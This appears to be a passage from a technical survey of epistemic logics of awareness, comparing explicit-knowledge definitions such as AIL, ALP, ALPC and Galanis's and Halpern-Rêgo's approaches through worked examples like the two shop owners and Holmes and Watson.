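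AIL can express more than the older logic. Kubono and Tojo prove this by comparing a three-world model with a one-world model, and the same method works for the geometry example. Deleting v and u leaves only w. Every formula of the older language keeps its truth value at w, because the older operators depend only on accessible worlds, and w was already the only world accessible from w. But E_b p₄ in the new sense changes from false to true, so no formula of the older language can mean the same thing.

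In the other direction, the older logic embeds into AIL. The translation replaces each old E_i φ with I_i φ ∧ A_i φ, and a formula is valid in the older logic exactly when its translation is valid in AIL. So a modeller who adopts AIL can still express explicit knowledge in the old sense.

Kubono and Tojo also give a sound and complete axiom system. The closure makes completeness harder to prove, because the usual method of building one large model out of consistent sets of formulas fails. Consider an infinite set that contains ¬[∘⁺]_i φ and, for every n ≥ 1, a formula meaning that φ survives n steps. Any finite part of this set can be true at some world, but the whole set cannot. Kubono and Tojo therefore build a separate finite model for each formula, as logicians do for common knowledge.

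### Adding one atom, or every atom

To explain what [∘⁺] covers that implicit knowledge doesn't, the paper briefly adds two operators. [+Q]_i puts a set of atoms Q into agent i's awareness set at every world, and [−Q]_i takes them out. Neither changes the worlds or the accessibility relation. With 𝒫 for the set of all atoms, and leaving out the agent's subscript, the paper states:

- [∘⁺] φ → [+At(φ)] E [−At(φ)] φ
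- I φ ↔ [+𝒫] E [−𝒫] φ

The inner operator removes the new atoms before φ is evaluated. This makes no difference if φ is about the world or implicit knowledge. If φ is about awareness, the formulas can fail, because the operator also removes atoms that the agent already had.

For ordinary φ, the first formula means that if [∘⁺] φ holds, the agent explicitly knows φ as soon as she is aware of the atoms in φ. Making implicit knowledge explicit may require awareness of other atoms too, because by the second formula, implicit knowledge is what she would explicitly know if she were aware of everything. Student b implicitly knows p₄ and is already aware of its only atom, so adding that atom changes nothing. Adding p₃ helps because it lets her distinguish w from v. If the teacher asks whether the two angles add up to 60 degrees, b becomes aware of p₃ and, in this model, then explicitly knows that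 x is 30 degrees. The teacher has not told her that p₃ is true, and she may still be unaware of the exterior-angle rule that proves it.

This result depends on the assumption that awareness can change while everything else stays fixed. Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, open with an invented dinner conversation in which an economist doubts this assumption. Becoming aware of something changes a system's state of mind, so the economist asks why the system should then know explicitly just what it knew implicitly before. The computer scientist replies that they are comparing two states that differ only in awareness, as economists do when they vary one factor at a time. The economist likes the idea but finds it difficult to test, because asking the system about a proposition makes it aware of that proposition, so the test measures only explicit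 knowledge.

The second formula also requires that no two worlds agree on every atom, a condition the paper doesn't state. The paper's claim that implicit and explicit knowledge coincide for an agent who is aware of every atom requires this too. Models of communication often break this condition. Suppose Alice is aware of t_a and t_b, Bob is late, and Carol may have told Alice so in private. Bob can't tell whether she has. The product update gives one world where Alice has heard the news and another where she hasn't, with the same atoms true at both. In the second world, Alice considers it possible that Bob is on time.

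Awareness-indistinguishability compares only atoms and awareness sets, so it links the world where Carol has told Alice that Bob is late to the one where Carol said nothing. From that second world, accessibility leads to a world where Bob is on time. By the new definition, Alice therefore does not explicitly know that Bob is late, even though she is aware of every atom and Carol has just told her.

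The modeller can fix this by adding an atom for "Carol told Alice" and making Alice aware of it. But then Alice loses the knowledge again if she stops thinking about where she got it. This is a real drawback, because people know many things without having the source in mind.

### Inferences or worlds

Kubono and Tojo motivate their definition by the steps of a proof, but the definition contains no steps. Its test is whether φ stays true across a set of worlds. This is only sometimes a good proxy for whether the agent could have inferred φ from what she is aware of.

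The axioms of AIL make the gap visible. Axiom K holds for [∘⁺], just as it does for I. Together with the new definition, this gives

[∘⁺] φ ∧ [∘⁺](φ → ψ) → (A ψ → E ψ)

This is the formula they set out to avoid, with [∘⁺] in place of I. It still doesn't require awareness of φ, so an agent can be unaware of a premise and be credited with knowing the conclusion, as long as the premise is true at every world she can reach.

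Student b would be such an agent if the model left out v. She is aware of p₄, and the remaining worlds, w and u, differ on it, so from w she would reach only w. She would then explicitly know p₄ while still being unaware of p₃. A modeller might well leave v out, because it is geometrically impossible. At v, the sides are equal, angles opposite equal sides are equal, and x is 30 degrees, yet the two angles don't add up to 60. Kubono and Tojo can allow v because they treat geometrical facts as ordinary atoms that might have been false, rather than building Euclidean geometry into the logic. But then whether b explicitly knows p₄ depends on whether the modeller has included a geometrically impossible world.

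The definition also does not limit how far an agent can reason with the atoms she is aware of. If she is aware of a consequence of her explicit knowledge, she explicitly knows it, however long the proof. The same holds under the older definition when awareness is generated by atoms. Lorini and Song's belief bases avoid this result.

Kubono and Tojo acknowledge this limit. They describe a chess player who knows the rules perfectly but doesn't notice that she can give checkmate. She may be aware of every relevant proposition and still fail to find the mate, because there are too many lines of play to search. They attribute such failures to limited resources and set them aside. In AIL, the player explicitly knows about the mate once she is aware of all the atoms and her information implies it.

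Algorithmic knowledge, one of the approaches in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, suits student b better. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a formula and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent knows the formula if the answer is "Yes". For example, a chess algorithm that looks two moves ahead would return "?" when asked about a mate in four. Student b's algorithm would apply only the rules she is aware of. This represents what she can infer much more directly than a relation between worlds does.

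### The case for keeping the older definition

Defenders of the older definition can attribute the problem in b's case to the awareness sets. Under atom-generated awareness, b is aware of p₄ because she can understand the question. On the computing reading of awareness, the modeller can instead leave p₄ off b's list because she can't work out whether it is true, and then she doesn't explicitly know it. Halpern and Rêgo see this flexibility as the source of the approach's power. But the model then no longer represents b as understanding the question, which matters a lot if the purpose is to model a conversation.

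Economists have reached the older definition from another starting point. The unawareness structures of Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper have a separate space of states for each vocabulary, with maps called projections from richer spaces to poorer ones. Explicit knowledge is basic in these structures, which originally had no implicit knowledge. Belardinelli and Schipper add implicit knowledge, subject to conditions that keep it consistent with explicit knowledge, and prove that explicit knowledge of an event is implicit knowledge of it plus awareness of it.

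That proof relies on the conditions, and one of them decides the dispute with Kubono and Tojo. This condition requires that projecting to a poorer vocabulary preserve implicit knowledge. Suppose that states in the poorer space are identified by their atoms, as in Belardinelli and Schipper's worked figures. Dropping p₃ then merges w and v into a single state, and the condition requires b to consider the same possibilities there whether it was projected from w or v. She doesn't, because she is certain of p₄ at w but not at v, so the condition rules out the geometry model. If the projection instead keeps w and v as separate states with the same atoms, the condition allows the model, but b explicitly knows p₄ at w.

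The disagreement is over whether an agent's information about things she can think of may depend on things she can't. Suppose it may not, so that whenever w ≈_i v, each world accessible from v matches some world accessible from w on all of i's atoms. Then every step of the closure leads to a world that agrees on those atoms with one she already considered possible, and the old and new definitions agree on statements about the world, as opposed to statements about knowledge. On such statements, the definitions can differ only where her information would have been worse if some fact she is unaware of had been different.

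Kubono (2026), in *On Translating Epistemic Operators in a Logic of Awareness*, has since shown how to turn an AIL model into an unawareness structure, with a translation that preserves truth for part of the language. The comparison also shows that the two kinds of model capture different notions of implicit knowledge. So Belardinelli and Schipper's theorem doesn't refute AIL, but it shows that the older definition is more than a convenient stipulation.

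Van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2013), in *Knowledge, awareness, and bisimulation*, raise a further objection to the older definition, one that leaves its truth clause unchanged. They describe an agent who at world s considers only t possible, and at t would consider only u possible. She is aware of p at s but not at t. Since she couldn't think about p at t, whether p is true at u should make no difference to her at s. Yet E I p, "she explicitly knows that she implicitly knows p", is true at s exactly when p is true at u. They attribute the problem to the I inside the formula. If the language has explicit knowledge and awareness but no implicit knowledge, no formula can distinguish the two cases.

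They also define speculative knowledge, which is the notion closest to Kubono and Tojo's idea. An agent speculatively knows φ if φ is true at every state, in any model, that matches an accessible world as far as her awareness goes. She speculatively knows p ∨ ¬p without being aware of p, since it holds whether p is true or false. But she never speculatively knows an atom she is unaware of, because it is false at some matching state. For student b, speculative knowledge gives the same result as the older definition. The only world accessible from w is w itself, and any state that matches it for b must agree with it on p₄, so b speculatively knows that x is 30 degrees.

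The older definition is the safer default for modelling communicating agents. It gives the right result when Carol tells Alice that Bob is late, without an extra atom to record the message, and it doesn't depend on worlds that the agent's information has already excluded. AIL is worth the added complexity when an agent's answer would depend on a premise she can't think of and the modeller can specify which worlds differ only in that premise.

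## Reasoning about what another agent knows

Before telling a colleague something, a speaker has to judge what the colleague already knows. The speaker can misjudge this when the colleague's knowledge rests on a concept the speaker lacks. For example, a shop owner who has never heard of a supply route cannot reason that someone knows his plans because she knows about the route, so he cannot credit her with that knowledge. Kubono and colleagues built Awareness Logic with Partition (ALP) to represent such agents, with practical communication in mind. They argue that Fagin and Halpern's logic misrepresents these agents because it lets the owner know what she knows even though he is unaware of the route.

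### The two shops

The two store owners from the first section, a and b, are each considering whether to open a new store. Poor harvests have raised the cost of products, so a reckless expansion would lose a lot of money. Only a has heard of the cheap supply route, and she doesn't realise that b hasn't. She wants to predict his decision, because she may be at a disadvantage if he expands and she doesn't.

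Let p_a be "a expands", p_b "b expands" and n "the route exists". These three atoms give eight worlds, and w1 is the actual one:

| World | p_a | p_b | n | a also considers | b also considers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | true | none | none |
| w2 | true | true | false | w4 | w6 |
| w3 | true | false | true | none | none |
| w4 | true | false | false | w2 | w8 |
| w5 | false | true | true | none | none |
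| w6 | false | true | false | w8 | w2 |
| w7 | false | false | true | none | none |
| w8 | false | false | false | w6 | w4 |

If there is no route, each owner knows only his or her own decision. If there is a route, Kubono and colleagues assume that each owner's information is also enough to establish what the other will do. Owner a is aware of all three atoms, and b is aware of p_a and p_b.

Intuitively, b should know his own decision but not hers. He should also conclude that she doesn't know his, since he can't think of any way for her to find out. But under the older definition, he explicitly knows at w1 that she knows his decision:

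1. At w1, a considers only w1 possible. p_b is true there and she is aware of it, so E_a p_b is true.
2. b also considers only w1 possible, so I_b E_a p_b is true.
3. The only atom in E_a p_b is p_b, and b is aware of it, so E_b E_a p_b is true.

The same reasoning gives E_b p_a. Awareness of a formula depends only on which atoms occur in it. The atom n does not occur in E_a p_b, although a's knowledge of p_b depends on n.

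### An awareness set for each viewpoint

ALP uses the awareness-indistinguishability relation from the previous section, so b cannot tell w1 from w2, which differ only in n. It also adds a non-empty set 𝒜^i_j for each pair of agents i and j, which contains the atoms that j is aware of from i's viewpoint. So 𝒜^b_b contains the atoms b is really aware of, and 𝒜^b_a contains the atoms b takes a to be aware of. These sets must satisfy 𝒜^i_j ⊆ 𝒜^i_i. The rest is an ordinary S5 model, with an accessibility relation ~_j for each agent j.

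Under this condition, i can think j is aware of something only if i is aware of it herself. Owner b can't think of n, so he can't think of a as being aware of n. But the condition doesn't require i to be right about j. Even within her own vocabulary, i may think j is aware of more or less than j really is.

Write w ≈^i_j v if the two worlds agree on every atom in 𝒜^i_j. Explicit knowledge then has this clause:

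E^i_j φ is true at w if and only if At(φ) ⊆ 𝒜^i_j and φ is true at every world reachable from w by (~_j ∘ ≈^i_j)⁺.

Only the awareness in this clause depends on the viewpoint. The accessibility relation is j's own, whoever is thinking about j.

In the example, 𝒜^b_b and 𝒜^b_a are both {p_a, p_b}. The sets 𝒜^a_a and 𝒜^a_b both contain all three atoms, because a assumes that b has heard of the route too. From b's viewpoint, neither owner can tell w1 from w2, w3 from w4, w5 from w6 or w7 from w8. Now the evaluation at w1 runs differently:

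1. As b sees her, a can get from w1 to w2, from there to w4, and from there to w3. Since p_b is false at w3 and w4, E^b_a p_b is false at w1 and w2.
2. Starting from w5 or w6, she can reach w7 and w8, where p_b is also false. So E^b_a p_b is false at w5 and w6 too.
3. From w1, b himself can reach exactly w1, w2, w5 and w6.
4. So E^b_b E^b_a p_b is false at w1, and E^b_b ¬E^b_a p_b is true.

Agent b explicitly knows that a, as he sees her, doesn't know what he will do. He knows his own decision, since p_b is true at all four worlds he can reach, but he doesn't know hers. Merging each pair of worlds that he can't tell apart gives the model b would draw himself, which has four worlds, one for each combination of decisions.

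Agent b is wrong about a, since E^a_a p_b is true at w1. She is also wrong about b, whom she sees as aware of the route and able to reach only w1. E^a_a E^a_b p_a is therefore true. That is, a explicitly knows that b, as she sees him, knows she will expand, although the real b does not know this.

### Does the example need both additions?

The older definition went wrong at step 2, where b considers only w1 possible and so implicitly knows n, although nobody has told him about the route and he has seen no sign of it. If the modeller instead gives b the accessibility relation that his information supports, he considers w1, w2, w5 and w6 possible at w1. E_b E_a p_b and E_b p_a are then both false at w1, even under the older definition. A defender of that definition can therefore argue that the model is at fault.

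This reply works only when the agent lacks the information, so it doesn't help with an agent who has the evidence but overlooks it.

It also leaves b undecided about a. Under the older definition, agents know only truths, and a does know p_b, so b can't explicitly know that she doesn't know it. To represent his mistaken conclusion, the logic has to evaluate her knowledge using the awareness he attributes to her. I_b n is a questionable assumption about this story, but the need for viewpoints doesn't depend on it.

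### Completeness and the erratum

A logic is compact if the formulas in an infinite set can all be true together whenever those in every finite subset can. ALP is not compact, for the same reason that AIL is not. As with AIL, Kubono and colleagues prove completeness by building a separate finite model for each formula. Each model's worlds are the maximal consistent subsets of a finite set of formulas related to the original, such as its parts and their negations.

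Kubono and colleagues corrected a gap in their original proof in an erratum of February 2024. In ALP, an agent's awareness is the same at every world of a model. But two maximal consistent sets may differ on whether j is aware of p, so they can't always belong to the same model. The corrected proof starts from one such set and keeps only the sets reachable from it. Kubono and colleagues call the result a "divided model" and build one for each starting set.

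The erratum also adds three missing axioms. Write [∘⁺]^k_l φ for "φ is true at every world that l can reach, as k sees l". The axioms are:

- A^i_j φ → A^i_i φ;
- A^i_j φ → [∘⁺]^k_l A^i_j φ, for all agents k and l;
- ¬A^i_j φ → [∘⁺]^k_l ¬A^i_j φ, for all agents k and l.

The first expresses the condition on awareness sets, and the other two make all the worlds in a divided model agree about awareness.

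The versions also differ in an axiom. In the conference paper by Kubono and colleagues, the axiom is that any true formula j is aware of stays true at every world linked by ≈^i_j. This fails in the two-shop example, where I_a p_b is true at w1 and b is aware of it, but it is false at w2, which b can't distinguish from w1. The corrected version restricts the axiom to atoms.

The third new axiom implies that agent a knows something that, in the example, she hasn't realised. Owner b is unaware of n from his own viewpoint, so ¬A^b_b n is true. By the axiom, it is also true at every world a can reach. Since a is aware of n, E^a_a ¬A^b_b n follows, meaning that she explicitly knows that b is, from his own viewpoint, unaware of the route. But A^a_b n is also true, so the fixed awareness sets give her two conflicting views of b.

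### Chains of viewpoints

Suppose a learns that b has never heard of the route, so that 𝒜^a_b shrinks to {p_a, p_b}. She correctly stops thinking that he knows her decision, and E^a_b p_a becomes false at w1. She should also be able to infer that he underestimates what she knows. Kubono and colleagues express this as E^a_a E^a_b ¬E^a_a p_b and state that it is true at w1.

The formula is false by the paper's own definitions, because in *a*'s view of *b*, *b* can reach w1 from w1, and *a* knows p_b at w1. The formula uses 𝒜^a_a both for *a*'s actual awareness and for the awareness that *b* would attribute to her, and these should differ. ALP has no separate set for what *a* thinks *b* thinks *a* is aware of.

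Kubono supplies these sets in Awareness Logic with Partitions and Chains (ALPC), published in 2024. A chain is a finite sequence of agents, and each chain θ has its own awareness set 𝒜_θ. For example, 𝒜_(a,b,a) contains the atoms that a believes b believes a is aware of. The clause for E_θ φ is the same as before, using 𝒜_θ and the accessibility relation of the last agent in the chain. Three rules govern the chains:

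- Extending a chain can never add atoms, so 𝒜_(a,b,a) ⊆ 𝒜_(a,b) ⊆ 𝒜_(a).
- Repeating an agent immediately makes no difference, so (a,b,b) has the same set as (a,b).
- Inside E_θ or A_θ, any further operator for explicit knowledge or awareness must have a chain that continues θ, up to such repetitions.

Under the last rule, E_(a) E_(a,b) p is a formula but E_(a) E_(b) p is not, so anything a knows about b must concern b as she pictures him. The rule also excludes E_(a) ¬A_(b) n, the counterpart of ALP's awkward consequence.

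Kubono's version of the two shops assumes that if the route exists, both owners expand, so it leaves out w3, w5 and w7. Owner a still wrongly believes that b is aware of the route. She also believes that b believes she is unaware of it. So 𝒜_(a) and 𝒜_(a,b) contain all three atoms, while 𝒜_(b), 𝒜_(b,a) and 𝒜_(a,b,a) contain only p_a and p_b.

At w1, a reaches only w1, so E_(a) p_b is true. With the smaller set 𝒜_(a,b,a), the imagined a can reach w4 from w1 through w2, and b doesn't expand at w4, so E_(a,b,a) p_b is false. It is also false at the other four worlds, so E_(a) E_(a,b) ¬E_(a,b,a) p_b is true throughout the model. Owner a knows what b will do and knows that b, as she pictures him, thinks she doesn't know. Replacing 𝒜_(a,b) with {p_a, p_b} leaves the nested formula true, so ALPC also covers the case where she has discovered his unawareness.

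However, the five-world version makes a's knowledge of p_b look doubtful. Kubono argues that she knows it on the grounds that both owners should expand if there is such a cheap supplier. But b has never heard of the supplier, so it can't be his reason for expanding. Owner a is right about his decision, but she reaches that belief by wrongly assuming that he knows about the route, and philosophers don't usually count such a belief as knowledge.

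A modeller can include chains of any finite length, but the set of chains must be finite. Common knowledge requires nesting of every depth, and Kubono leaves it to future work. He notes that it would be useful to have common knowledge both from the perspective of a fully aware observer and from that of an agent with limited awareness.

### Holmes, Watson and the dog

The economist Spyros Galanis had studied this kind of mistake earlier, in models of markets where some investors understand much more than others. *Unawareness of Theorems* (Galanis 2011) illustrates it with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. Someone has stolen a horse and killed its keeper, and the two want to know whether there was an intruder in the stable. The dog didn't bark, so Holmes infers that there wasn't. In Galanis's terms, Holmes knows the theorem "no barking implies no intruder".

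Watson has the same evidence, but he never thinks of the dog. He thinks of other ways in which Holmes could have found out, such as asking a police officer, and correctly rules them out. He concludes that Holmes doesn't know. Unlike owner b, Watson has the information but overlooks it, so changing his accessibility relation would misdescribe him.

Each of Holmes's states specifies whether the dog barked and whether there was an intruder. The theorem rules out the state with an intruder and no barking, which leaves three. Holmes knows that there was no intruder only in the state where the dog was silent. Watson's states specify only whether there was an intruder, so he has two.

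The unawareness structures of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper determine what Holmes knows in Watson's states by projecting his knowledge down from the richer states. Two richer states project to Watson's "no intruder" state. Holmes knows whether there was an intruder in the one where the dog was silent, but not in the one where it barked. No description of Holmes in Watson's state can match both, so these structures cannot represent the example. Galanis drops the requirement that projection preserve knowledge, and in his model Holmes considers both answers possible in Watson's states.

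This gives each vocabulary its own description of what Holmes knows. Galanis (2010), in *Syntactic Foundations for Unawareness of Theorems*, turns the idea into a logic. Let K_j^α φ mean that j knows φ, as described in a vocabulary α. Two of the axioms are:

- K_j^α φ → φ;
- K_j^α φ → K_j^β φ, if α ⊆ β.

A richer vocabulary may add to what an agent counts as knowing, but it never takes anything away. If vocabulary α has no term for the dog and vocabulary β does, Holmes can fail to know φ relative to α but know it relative to β. Watson's claim that Holmes doesn't know φ is made relative to α, and it is true there.

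Dropping the truth axiom to allow false beliefs would be simpler, but Galanis rejects this approach because it would also allow every other kind of mistake, including numerical ones. He wants agents who are rational apart from this one error.

In Galanis's models, agents can underestimate each other's awareness but can't overestimate it. His axioms make an agent's awareness of an atom the same in every vocabulary that can express it, so anyone who "knows" that another agent is aware of something is right. Owner a therefore can't mistakenly credit b with awareness of the route. In ALP a can make this mistake, because the modeller may choose any 𝒜^a_b within 𝒜^a_a. This is an important advantage for modelling communication, since speakers often leave things out because they wrongly assume that the listener has heard of them.

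ALP has no account of where 𝒜^a_b comes from. In the 2007 version of Galanis's *Unawareness of Theorems*, i attributes to j the richest vocabulary that j has in every state i considers possible, so i credits j with an atom only if i is sure that j has it. Galanis repeats the construction for sequences of agents, which resemble Kubono's later chains. Galanis derives the vocabulary each agent attributes to the others from what that agent considers possible, while Kubono leaves the modeller to supply it.

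### Error without doubt

ALP and ALPC fix each awareness set for the whole model, so owner a can be right or wrong about whether b has heard of the route, but she can't be unsure. Kubono acknowledges the related problem that the logic can't describe an agent with no belief at all about another's awareness. He suggests replacing each fixed set with a function that assigns a set to every world.

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* defines a logic with such a function but no viewpoints. In this logic, a can be unsure whether b is aware of n, but she can't explicitly know that he is when he isn't, because explicit knowledge is always true. ALP and ALPC can represent this kind of error, and Kubono's suggested change to ALPC would let it represent doubt as well.

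The choice affects what the model predicts about b. In ALP, he concludes that a doesn't know his decision. In the 2025 logic, he can reach w1, where she knows it, and w2, where she doesn't, so he doesn't explicitly know whether she does. Being undecided is safer for him but hard to explain, because w1 keeps him from concluding that she doesn't know, and in w1 she knows through the supply route, which he can't think of.

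### Are these mistakes knowledge?

Kubono describes a's conclusions about b as knowledge rather than belief because E_(a) E_(a,b) φ → E_(a,b) φ is valid. This formula has the form of the truth axiom, but it only concerns b as a imagines him. The corresponding formula for the real b, E_(a) E_(a,b) φ → E_(b) φ, is not valid. In the two-shops example, E_(a) E_(a,b) p_a is true at w1 but E_(b) p_a is false. If a told a business partner "b knows that I'm expanding", the partner would take her to mean the real b and be misled.

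Kubono reads A_(a,b) φ as "a believes that b is aware of φ". It is odd to call a conclusion that depends on this belief "knowledge", and "belief" would be a better word.

Galanis defends Watson in a similar way, arguing that he makes no mistake within the bounds of his awareness. Nobody with only Watson's concepts could infer the answer from the dog. But Galanis admits that Watson makes a mistake outside those bounds, and traces it to one of three false beliefs. Watson may think that he is aware of everything, that Holmes is unaware of whatever Watson is unaware of, or that anything extra Holmes is aware of doesn't help answer the question. A more careful Watson would believe none of these and would conclude only that Holmes hasn't found the answer in any way Watson can think of.

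An example from Galanis's 2007 version shows how such a conclusion can be overturned. It is raining, and agent k is in a basement with no windows. Agent j reasons that k can't see outside and so doesn't know that it is raining. Agent i knows that the basement has a computer connected to an outdoor camera, and that k knows this too, so i concludes that k knows it is raining. In Galanis's model, both conclusions count as knowledge, each in its own vocabulary.

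Now suppose k performs some action only when he knows it is raining, and j sees him do it. If j is confident in his own reasoning, he has to conclude that k is aware of something that j is not, although j can't say what. ALP and ALPC can't express this conclusion, because their awareness operators apply only to particular formulas.

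## Knowing that one is unaware of something

Galanis's agent j has to conclude that k is aware of something that j is not, although j can't say what it is. People are often in this position. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient, but he can't list the ones he has never heard of. Someone who asks "is there anything else I should consider?" must likewise know, or at least suspect, that they are unaware of something.

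When atoms generate awareness, agent i cannot explicitly know that she is unaware of a specific proposition q. To explicitly know ¬A_i q, she would have to be aware of q, which contradicts ¬A_i q. This restriction does not apply under the computing reading of awareness, since a person can know that she can't work out the weekday of July 26, 5018 in ten seconds.

### Modica and Rustichini's difficulty

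Economists tried to define awareness from a single knowledge operator K, without awareness sets. *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (Modica and Rustichini, 1999) defines an agent as aware of φ if she knows φ or knows that she doesn't know it (Kφ ∨ K¬Kφ). Under this definition, principle 5 of S5 makes every agent aware of everything, so the principle has to be dropped. The paper also requires awareness to be symmetric, meaning that an agent is aware of φ exactly when she is aware of ¬φ.

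Modica and Rustichini showed in 1994 that symmetry makes principle 5 derivable again. In the short derivation that follows, Uψ means "the agent is unaware of ψ", that is, ¬Kψ ∧ ¬K¬Kψ.

1. She can't know Uψ. Knowing it would include knowing ¬Kψ, and Uψ implies that she doesn't know ¬Kψ.
2. So ¬K Uψ is valid, and by necessitation she knows it. By the definition, she is therefore aware of Uψ.
3. By symmetry, she is aware of ¬Uψ, so either K¬Uψ or K¬K¬Uψ.
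4. If K¬Uψ, then ¬Uψ by principle T.
5. By principle 4, Kψ implies K¬Uψ. So if she knows that she doesn't know ¬Uψ, she also knows that she doesn't know ψ, and again ¬Uψ.

Either way, she is aware of every formula ψ. Line 2 is the suspicious step, where she becomes aware of Uψ merely because it occurs in a logical truth.

Modica and Rustichini's remedy blocks this step. In their system, an agent who knows φ also knows an equivalent formula only if the two contain the same atoms. Agents still know the trivial truth ⊤, but ⊤ contains no atoms, so knowing it doesn't make them aware of ψ. An agent can then be aware of some atoms and unaware of others.

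### The impossibility result

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, prove a more general result. They work with events, which are sets of states. K(E) is the set of states where the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set where she is unaware of E. They leave U undefined and only require three axioms:

- **Plausibility:** if she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
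- **KU introspection:** she never knows that she is unaware of E.
- **AU introspection:** if she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of E.

A variant of the Watson story illustrates the problem. In state a there is a human intruder and the dog barks. In state b the intruder is a dog and the cat howls. In state c there is no intruder and both animals are silent. Watson understands the noises but not the silence, so in a and b he knows which state he is in, but in c he considers all three possible.

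At c, Watson doesn't know {a}, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on at every level. If unawareness means lacking knowledge at every level, then U({a}) is {c}. Under this definition, there is no state where Watson is unaware of {c}. So at c he is unaware of {a} but aware of the event that he is unaware of it, which violates AU introspection.

The theorem shows that no other choice of U would help. It needs one further assumption, necessitation, which here means that the agent always knows S, the set of all states. Schipper gives a very short proof:

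1. Suppose that at some state the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U(E).
2. By plausibility, she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, she fails to know U(E) at every state, so "she doesn't know U(E)" is the event S.
4. So she doesn't know S, which contradicts necessitation.

Dekel and colleagues also prove a version that replaces necessitation with monotonicity, which means that an agent who knows E knows every event that E implies. In that version, an agent who is unaware of even one event knows nothing.

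They trace the result to two assumptions behind standard state spaces. One is that every state is a real possibility, where ordinary logic holds. The other, event-sufficiency, is that if two statements are true at the same states, the agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither. Fagin and Halpern's logic drops event-sufficiency. In it, p ∨ ¬p and q ∨ ¬q are true at the same states, but the cook who isn't thinking about her phone is aware of only the first.

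The theorem is also consistent with the doctor's case, since KU introspection concerns only particular events. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of.

In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) objects to necessitation. Rathke argues that an agent who is unaware of something violates necessitation anyway, so it can't count against standard state spaces, and that a revised version of it leaves room for unawareness. But under the version of the impossibility result that uses monotonicity, Rathke's unaware agents can know something only if the model also gives up monotonicity or one of the three axioms.

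Fritz and Lederman (2015) raise a more serious objection in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*. The theorem assumes that the axioms hold at every state, including states that are in the model only because the agent considers them possible. Lines 1 and 2 of the proof suggest that this assumption is too strong. If the agent doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E), she must consider possible a state where she does know U(E), and KU introspection fails there. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which necessitation and monotonicity hold throughout, and all three axioms hold at a state where the agent is unaware of an event.

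However, they also prove an impossibility result of their own, which requires its axioms to hold at only one state. It assumes symmetry and that anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of both conjuncts. Suppose the agent is aware of some event E, and let F be any other event. E is the same event as "E and S", so she is aware of S. By symmetry, she is aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same as "the empty event and F", so she is aware of F.

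Fritz and Lederman distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts for it, and being able to process it. They argue that two important notions of awareness don't satisfy the conjunction principle. Standard state spaces may therefore still work for those notions. Atom-generated awareness satisfies both principles, so it needs a richer model.

### Quantifying over formulas

To represent the doctor's case, Halpern and Rêgo add variables that stand for formulas. "Agent i explicitly knows that there is something she is unaware of" becomes E_i ∃x ¬A_i x. The formula contains no name for the missing proposition, so the contradiction above doesn't arise.

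A formula ∀x φ is true at a world if φ is true there no matter which quantifier-free sentence replaces x. The variable ranges over sentences, rather than over truth values or sets of worlds as is usual in logic, because awareness depends on the formula itself. The sentences must be quantifier-free because otherwise the definition would be circular, since evaluating ∀x x would require substituting ∀x x for x and evaluating the same formula again.

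Their worked example has an investor (agent 1), a broker (agent 2) and a single world. Both are aware of p, that the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow. Only the broker is aware of q, that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's awareness set also contains ∃x(A_2 x ∧ ¬A_1 x), so he explicitly knows that the broker is aware of something he is not. The broker explicitly knows that he is aware of q and the investor is not. Oddly, he doesn't explicitly know the investor's "there is something" statement, because it is missing from his own awareness set. A modeller can fix this by requiring anyone who is aware of a statement about q to be aware of the corresponding "there is something" statement.

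With only one world, the investor's implicit knowledge still identifies q. The doctor may know less. Suppose that in one world he considers possible, the oncologist is aware of a drug r, and in another she is aware of a drug s instead. The doctor is aware of neither. He then knows that she is aware of something he isn't, but no single formula fits that description in both worlds. In symbols, I_i ∃x(A_j x ∧ ¬A_i x) is true and ∃x I_i(A_j x ∧ ¬A_i x) is false.

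If atoms generate awareness, every agent is aware of ∃x ¬A_i x, because it contains no atoms. Halpern and Rêgo find this unreasonable for many applications and propose a weaker condition, but this changes the result only for agents who aren't aware of any atom. A program with ten atoms still counts as aware of the formula, even though it may have no way of representing the limits of its own vocabulary.

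The larger drawback is that validity is undecidable. Halpern and Rêgo prove this by translating first-order logic with a single two-place predicate into their language, and one agent is enough for the proof. They also give a complete axiom system, provided there are infinitely many atoms. Validity is therefore recursively enumerable, meaning that a program that lists all proofs will eventually confirm any valid formula, but no program can recognise every invalid one. Quantification alone doesn't always make validity undecidable, since validity is decidable for a single agent with S5 knowledge if the language has no awareness operator.

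### Being unsure whether anything is missing

The doctor is certain that he is missing something, but someone who asks "is there anything else?" may only suspect that she is. The 2006 logic can't represent this suspicion under the usual assumptions. If she knows what she is aware of, her awareness set is the same at every world she considers possible, and so is the set of all formulas. ∀x A_i x is therefore either true at all these worlds or false at all of them. Since she is automatically aware of this formula, she either explicitly knows that she is aware of everything or explicitly knows that she isn't.

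*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* solves this by giving each world its own language, given by a set of atoms. Quantifiers at a world range only over the sentences of its language, and a formula containing any other atom is neither true nor false there. Suppose an agent is aware only of p and considers two worlds possible, one with the language {p} and the other with {p, q}. She is aware of everything in the first language but not in the second, so she is unsure whether there is something she is unaware of.

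According to Halpern and Rêgo, Alice can consider the second world possible without being able to think of q because q works as a label for some concept she lacks, and a different label would not change what she knows. But the number of labels matters. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob is aware of something she isn't, and that Carol is aware of something that neither Alice nor Bob is aware of. Alice then has to consider possible a world with at least two atoms that she lacks.

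*A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness* (Ågotnes and Alechina, 2014) keeps the separate languages but removes the quantifiers. It adds two kinds of basic formula. C_i means that agent i is aware of everything, and R_ij means that agent j is aware of everything i is aware of.

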